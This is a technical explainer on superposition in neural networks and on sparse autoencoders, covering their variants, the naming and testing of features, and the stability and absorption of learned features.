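If each feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. Superposition gets round this limit by letting the directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

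Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and a feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

| Active features | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
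| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero. Whether this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active in a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the others, the probability that two or more are active together is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That is about 0.7% of inputs when *p* is 5%, and half of them when *p* is 50%.

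The alternative is to store A and B at right angles, leave out C and always guess its average. If each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle's expected error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, because two active features give an error of 0.5 and three give an error of 3. When *p* is 5%, the triangle's error is about twelve times smaller (0.0039 against 0.0475). When *p* is 50%, it is more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25). The two layouts have equal error when each feature is active in a third of inputs.

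Overlap also complicates the study of weights. A later neuron that reads A's direction automatically gets a weight of −0.5 from B and from C, even if its computation needs neither. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such weights as a central problem for explaining a model in general rather than its behaviour on one example.

### What training does with too many features

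Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find layouts of this kind without being told to. They generated lists of *n* numbers, with each number standing for one feature. A number was zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list *x* into *m* numbers and tried to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

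The matrix *W* holds one direction per feature, and *b* is a list of constants that can cancel small false readings. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU represented only the most important features at every level of sparsity. Larger versions, such as 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

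When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference to zero, as with the readings of −0.5 above, so it causes no error. In a linear network, all overlap adds error, so the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also measured the share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

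Here *W*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *Ŵ*ᵢ is that direction scaled to length one. In the triangle, each feature's share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In networks trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few values, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Features switched abruptly between being dropped, sharing a dimension and having their own.

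Larger spaces have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiments show that superposition occurs in trained networks, but the researchers had made up the features in those networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### The case for sparse dictionaries

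If real networks also use superposition, it may be possible to undo it. A long list of numbers that are mostly zero can often be recovered from a much shorter list of their weighted sums, which is the basis of a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a dictionary, a large set of learned directions. Four premises support the expectation that those directions will match the network's concepts:

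1. The network represents many concepts.
2. The layer has too few dimensions to give each concept its own.
3. Only a few concepts are active on any one input.
4. Each concept has a fixed direction, and the activation is their weighted sum.

Nobody has an independent count of the concepts in a language model. Researchers usually take polysemantic neurons and the millions of features in large dictionaries as evidence that there are many, but both have other explanations. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues' finding that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

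The MLP in a transformer block usually expands the residual stream into a much longer vector of neuron activations. Barez and colleagues cite recent research that found these activations easier to interpret directly. The case for a dictionary is therefore stronger for the residual stream, where many concepts share a shorter vector. Designers can also leave less room for superposition by limiting how many neurons or weights a network may use at once.

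### Concepts that occur together

Rare activation prevents interference in the triangle only if the features are active at different times. If A, B and C are each active in 5% of inputs but always together, none of them can be recovered. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks avoided this by giving correlated features perpendicular directions if there was room and placing them side by side if there was not. With even less room, the networks merged two correlated features and stored only their sum. No dictionary could then separate the two, because the activations no longer contain the difference between them.

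Overlap between correlated features can improve the readings. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network with a single dimension gives both the value 0.71. When they appear, the activation is 1.41 and each word's reading is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the other word. If one word appeared alone, both readings would be 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) observed this with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of 1.6 million passages and trained a network like the one in *Toy Models* to compress the records. "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but in real passages the R-squared was above 0.5. Surrounding words improved the reconstruction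 in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU suppressed false readings in similar passages without the word, so the network used helpful overlap while also filtering out harmful overlap.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that accounts for such patterns. They multiply the overlap of two directions by how often both features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. For A and B in the triangle, this gives −0.5 × 0.0025 × 1 = −0.00125 if each is independently active 5% of the time, and −0.125 at 50%, a hundredfold difference at the same angle. If the value is positive, the two contributions reinforce each other. Costa and Tolooshams call this constructive interference, but it does not guarantee a more accurate reconstruction.

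Correlated concepts are harder for a dictionary to separate. If part of the reading for "Christmas" is evidence of "December", a direction labelled "Christmas" carries information about both.

### Circles and other curved shapes

The main objection to linear coding is that some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into two independent parts, and dog breeds might split into parts that are never active together. A circular feature can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values and both are usually nonzero.

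*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to curved shapes in general. It describes an activation as a sum of points, each on its own curve or surface, with the single direction as the simplest case. The paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures and colours along such shapes.

A sparse dictionary can still rebuild a curve, either with a small group of directions that together span the whole shape or with many directions that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real sparse autoencoders mix the two. A researcher looking at one direction may then see a detector for a narrow range of temperatures and miss the temperature scale it belongs to. Two dictionaries could also divide the same curve in different places and rebuild it equally well.

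Some apparently continuous curves behave more like sets of separate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the weekday circle. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

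The days of the week, the best-known counterexample to linear coding, are weaker evidence against it than they seemed, since a model could represent the seven days as seven overlapping directions. But days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

Prieto and colleagues propose an explanation for how separate features could form a circle. January appears in text with February and December more often than with August, and a standard statistical summary of these co-occurrences already arranges the months in a circle. Their compressing network reproduced that circle. They call the months presence-coding features, which record whether something is there.

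Value-coding features instead record a quantity, and can form shapes without any co-occurrence in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, showing it each pair only once. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities not used to fit it with an R-squared of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions encoding those coordinates, and to 22% when they removed them.

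The resulting map is consistent with linear coding, because two directions account for it completely. But it conflicts with the assumption that features are rarely active, because every city has a latitude and a longitude. Ages and blood pressures are similar, because every patient has both.

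## How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations. Its training uses neither a list of concepts to find nor information about what the model later does with the activations. Researchers name the features afterwards, then change them in the running model to check the names.

### From activations to a dictionary

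Researchers first run the model on a large dataset and record the activations at one point, such as the residual stream after the middle layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded activations for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, 10 billion in all, and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many passages.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into a longer list *f*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary:

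$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W(h - b) + c\bigr)$$

Each row of *W* is a direction along which the encoder looks for one feature. The constants *b* centre the activations, and the constants *c* set how strong the evidence must be before an entry becomes positive. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions *d*ᵢ in proportion to the entries:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

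Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the following loss, averaged over the recorded activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the entries, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with twice as many entries as the layer has dimensions could reconstruct the layer perfectly with a useless dictionary that only copies each coordinate, using one entry for positive values and another for negative ones.

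Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but it would give training no signal about which way to adjust an entry, because that number stays the same when the entry changes slightly. The directions *d*ᵢ must have length one. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every entry and doubling every direction.

Older dictionary methods search for the best few directions separately for each activation, which is too slow for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the model itself could not detect. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model should also be able to detect the features the encoder can.

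### Keeping only a few entries

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active. If a single feature is active with strength *a* and the autoencoder gives it an entry *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With the penalty weight λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 0.9 gets an entry of 0.7. This is called shrinkage, and most later versions of the method avoid it by choosing the active entries differently.

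The table compares four versions on two invented inputs, using a dictionary of four perpendicular features. The column headings give the encoder's values before any penalty or selection.

| Version | Simple input: 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | Complex input: 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0 |
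| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.3, 0.3, 0.65, 0.3 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the K largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so researchers don't have to tune λ. It also keeps a weak second feature for the simple input and drops a strong third one for the complex input.

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so complex inputs can use more features than simple ones. In this example, it keeps the four largest entries across both inputs. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this comparison so that an input's features do not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

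JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The jump at the threshold has no usable gradient for training, so researchers substitute an approximate one. Gated autoencoders, an earlier remedy for shrinkage, use one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to set its strength.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next larger one. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own. This is meant to protect broad features. In an ordinary large dictionary, a feature for the word "short" can also encode that the word begins with S, so the broader feature for words beginning with S stays inactive on "short". Barez and colleagues call this absorption. The smallest dictionary has little room for single-word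 features, so it is more likely to keep the broad one.

In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds do not really measure an input's complexity, because one concept detected several times can produce several high values. Their autoencoder adds a small network that predicts a suitable K for each input.

### Dead features

Some dictionary entries never become active. If an entry's value before the ReLU is negative for every input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the reconstruction, so training cannot repair it. Barez and colleagues list three common causes: an unlucky starting direction, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from features that have already captured the common patterns.

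In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 features were dead, meaning that they never activated across 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features.

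Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by a procedure they called resampling, which they ran four times during training:

1. They found the features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 training steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's error on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead feature, choosing badly rebuilt ones more often.
3. They pointed the feature's decoder and encoder directions at that activation.
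4. They made the new encoder direction only a fifth as long as those of working features, so that the revived feature would at first respond weakly and disturb little.

The procedure gave more interpretable features and a lower loss, though the loss still jumped with each use. Other researchers introduce the sparsity penalty gradually, or add a term to the loss that keeps entries in use.

### Why the encoder needs its own directions

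A tied encoder uses each feature's direction *d*ᵢ both to detect the feature and to rebuild the activation. This is simpler, but it can go wrong, as the three overlapping directions from the superposition example show. Here the dictionary consists of A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), with K = 2 and no constants.

The tied encoder's values are the readings from that example, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly when only A is active. When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1, but the encoder gives each feature a value of only 0.5. The decoder therefore returns 0.5A + 0.5B = (0.25, 0.43). The autoencoder chooses the right two features but rebuilds the activation at half its length. The missing part has length 0.5, so the squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length.

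Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the values for the pair but give A a value of 2 when it appears alone. A separate encoder can do better if some pairs never occur. Suppose A and B sometimes appear together, while C always appears alone. The encoder can measure A along (1, 0.58), which is perpendicular to B, and B along (0, 1.15), which is perpendicular to A. It can still measure C along C's own direction.

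| Active features | Correct entries | Tied encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A and C | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |

The separate encoder is right in all four cases that occur. It does worse than the tied encoder in the last row, a combination it was not built for, and misses A completely. No encoder of this kind could handle every pair. To give A the same value with or without B and C, its detecting direction for A would have to be perpendicular to both B and C. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition, and it cannot detect A. Training therefore fits an encoder to the combinations of features in its data, and the encoder may fail on a population in which other features occur together.

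Real encoders show the same adjustment. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The features' decoder directions were very similar, but their encoder directions were further apart, which helped the encoder distinguish them. Neel Nanda repeated the study on another small model and reported, in a comment published with the original, that a typical feature's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

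Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines what activates the feature, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the residual stream. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, propose a compromise in which one learned linear map, shared by all features, converts decoder directions into encoder directions. The features their autoencoder learned without such a map were much less useful to probes.

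### How a feature gets its name

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions. To name one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs share. For a patient-record model, these could be the fifty points in patients' histories where the feature was most active. If nearly all of these points follow a high troponin result, "raised troponin" is a plausible name.

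Looking only at the text that activates a feature most strongly can miss its weaker responses to other things, so Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the words the feature or neuron made more likely. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about a typical neuron. These ratings reflect one person's judgement on a small sample.

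Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models now write most labels. Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 read 49 examples, with the feature's activity marked on each token, and write a short explanation. In a new session, Claude received only that explanation and 60 unseen passages, and predicted the feature's activity on every token. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Claude also judged which words the feature would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

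Noroozi and colleagues use a simpler test. A language model writes a label from 12 passages, then has to tell 8 new passages that activate the feature apart from 8 that activate other features. The other features have different subjects, which makes the task easier, so a label such as "medical text" could pass even if the feature responds only to kidney disease.

A good label should be specific, meaning the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive, meaning the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating passages per feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Almost all the passages that most strongly activated a Golden Gate Bridge feature mentioned the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included some about other bridges and monuments.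 The team found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

Bricken and colleagues could measure both for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because software can recognise the characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. But the feature stayed inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a second Arabic feature was active. Someone who used only the first feature to find Arabic text would miss those instances. Similarly, a "heart attack" feature in a patient-record model could activate only for patients who had a heart attack, yet stay inactive for many others who also had one.

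Labels drawn from activating examples also don't show how a feature affects the output. Liu and Deng estimate this from the weights by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens it promotes. With the thresholds they chose, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 language models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as spellings and translations of "your". The other features may still have a role, such as directing attention, but a label that names a topic may not describe that role.

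### Testing a feature by changing it

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution, *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, from the activation and letting the model continue running. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding the feature at its highest observed value made the model continue a list of numbers with Arabic script. The autoencoder's training used only the activations, not their effects on the output, so these results are independent evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

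In one Gemma and one Llama model, Liu and Deng ablated 100 features per layer that each favoured a coherent group of tokens. The score of a feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating other features from the same layer, matched for the size of the change to the activation, changed that score by 0.02 to 0.13. These matched features serve as a control, because any large enough change to an activation will affect the output in some way.

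Steering sets a feature to a value it would not otherwise have. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on computer functions that add numbers. When they increased it while the model was reading a function that multiplies, the model answered that the function turned 1 and 2 into 3 because it returns their sum.

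A third feature was active on mistakes in code. Increasing its activation made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Making its activation strongly negative led the model to respond to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

These experiments show that a direction can push the output in the expected way. They are weaker evidence about normal behaviour, because interesting effects usually required values outside the range the feature reaches by itself. When a feature was set to around 100 times its maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token. Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features with steering directions derived from a few contrasting examples. Two of those directions worked about as well as the features, and five did not produce useful changes. The researchers had picked features they knew worked, and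 they expected more labelled examples to narrow the gap.

Ablation is more informative about normal behaviour, but it needs a separate run of the model for every active feature. Its effects can be estimated with less computation by multiplying a feature's activity by the rate at which the output changes along the feature's direction. On two prompts, this estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activity alone. The most active features were therefore often not the ones that mattered for the answer.

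### Changing a feature without adding reconstruction error

One way to edit a feature is to encode the activation, change one entry, decode the list and pass the result to the next layer. This applies the edit but also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and a researcher could mistake the effect of that loss for the effect of the feature. Even without an edit, the tied encoder above would replace (0.5, 0.87) with (0.25, 0.43).

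Researchers measure the damage with the share of loss recovered, which compares the model's prediction error in three conditions:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{reconstruction}}}{E_{\text{zero}} - E_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the prediction error is 3.00 normally, 4.00 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and 3.21 when they use the reconstructions instead. Setting the activations to zero raises the error by 1.00, and using the reconstructions avoids 0.79 of that increase, so the share recovered is 79%. Bricken and colleagues measured 79% for their dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for one of 131,072.

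Noroozi and colleagues' recent autoencoders recovered between 97% and 99% in Gemma-2-2B. High scores are less impressive than they look because the baseline is setting activations to zero, which does unusual damage. In the residual stream, it deletes everything the model has computed so far.

The remedy is to keep the part that the autoencoder missed. Write the activation as *h* = *ĥ* + *e*, where *e* is the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues change the reconstruction from *ĥ* to *ĥ*′ and add the original *e* back:

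$$h' = \hat{h}' + e = h + (\hat{h}' - \hat{h})$$

The decoder only adds directions, so changing feature *i* from *f*ᵢ to *f*ᵢ′ gives

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

The method keeps the model's own activation and adds only the change caused by the edit. Ablation sets *f*ᵢ′ to zero.

The formula does not correct the error when an encoder gives a feature the wrong strength. When A and B are both active, the tied encoder gives B a value of 0.5, so ablating B subtracts only half of it and leaves (0.75, 0.43). The separate encoder gives B a value of 1, and the same formula leaves (1, 0), which is A. A feature can therefore seem unimportant because the unexplained part of the activation still contains some of its concept.

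### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, small enough for them to trace each feature's effect on the output almost directly. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Larger dictionaries often divided a feature into narrower ones, an effect they called feature splitting. For example, the single feature for base64 text in the 512-feature dictionary became three in the 4,096-feature dictionary. They suggested that a small dictionary might serve as a summary of a larger one, so the exact size might matter less than it seems.

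It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model when Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus again explained randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons.

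Even a dictionary of 34 million features did not cover everything Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. The model could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on its frequency. A dictionary with *N* working features was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once per *N* tokens. By that rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features. The dictionary may still represent a rarer concept by combining features, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" for New York City.

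This is a serious limitation for medical models. A rare disease may matter greatly to the patients who have it, but it contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may not learn a feature for it.

Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), applied TopK to language models and scaled it up to GPT-4. One of their dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, this approach avoids shrinkage and removes the need to tune λ.

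### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, address this for MLP layers. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but its encoder receives the MLP's input and its decoder is trained to produce the MLP's output. Each feature therefore represents a step in the calculation, detecting something in the input and adding something to the output.

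Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a simplified copy of the model. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing the active features and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. If the graph works as intended, it traces the steps from prompt to output, which a list of active features cannot do.

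To make the contributions add up, researchers fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add corrections for whatever the transcoder missed. With both, the copy matches the original exactly on that prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues left both out in an 18-layer model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The graphs also do not show why the model attended where it did. This would be a large omission for a tabular foundation model, which uses attention to compare a new row with the labelled ones.

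The method's computing requirements have limited its use. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the model's depth, and Barez and colleagues put training for Gemma-2-9B at about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

### Versions in use in 2026

Researchers now use the L1 autoencoder mainly as a baseline. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU and TopK are the most common choices for models with between 1 billion and 10 billion weights. Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for its Gemma models, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, use JumpReLU, and a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B uses TopK. JumpReLU gives the best reconstructions for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning. TopK is easier to set up, usually with K between 32 and 150.

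Noroozi and colleagues compared their own design with TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. It beat the available rivals on a benchmark that tests how well a few features identify concepts in text. On a broader set of 113 tasks, it was only slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU, and a Matryoshka autoencoder beat it at one of the two layers tested. More generally, Barez and colleagues also report that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations more accurately with the same number of features is often no better for the tasks researchers want the features for.

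## Whether the features found are the model's own units

A dictionary can rebuild a model's activations accurately with features the model does not use. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes as six directions, and represents a blue square by adding "blue" to "square". A small dictionary could learn those six directions, with two active for each object. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, and would need only one active feature per object. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly and all their features have sensible labels, but only the first matches how the network stores objects. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why training for sparsity favours the nine-feature dictionary.

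Researchers can't check a dictionary's features directly against a language model's true units, so they test what should follow if the two matched. Retraining the dictionary should give the same features, and a larger dictionary should add features without rearranging the old ones. The results should depend on what the network learned in training. The features should compare well with simpler methods of detecting or changing a concept, and each should be active whenever its concept is present.

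### Training again from another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

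The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. About 35% of the features in one Pythia dictionary had no match in any of eight others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One was labelled as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label could distinguish activating from non-activating passages 86.5% of the time. The nearest feature in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

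How unstable the features are depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match for each feature. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and their model and dictionaries were smaller, which tends to increase overlap. They also compared several versions of the method, each with 16,384 features:

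| Version | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

The older L1 version is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more stable, and suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off between kept and discarded entries gives training more possible solutions.

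In GPT-2, removing unstable features from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

However, the unstable features lay in a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part were nearly the same from run to run. The autoencoders seem to find the same region each time but divide it differently, much as one could map a city with axes running north and east or north-east and north-west. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered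 the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders found roughly the same plane. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but other mechanisms may also contribute to it in GPT-2.

More training data reduces the share of unstable features up to a point. In GPT-2, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed and compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2.2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 28.9%. Yet the 50-million-token dictionary preserved the model's predictions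 nearly as well as the reference did, so checking only reconstruction would not reveal that most of its features could still change with more training data.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary had one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

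Absorption is more serious because it leaves a feature inactive on some tokens that fit its label, and the label gives no sign of these gaps. It follows from the sparsity penalty whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and the token "short" has a strength of 1 along each. Rebuilding the activation from two separate features takes two entries of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. The autoencoder could instead learn a single direction halfway between the two, which rebuilds the same activation with one entry of 1.41. This lowers the penalty to 1.41, provided the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short". In a TopK autoencoder, using the single direction frees one of the K places.

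Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's unit for the broader feature stopped responding when both were present, and the unit for the narrower feature included part of the broader feature's direction.

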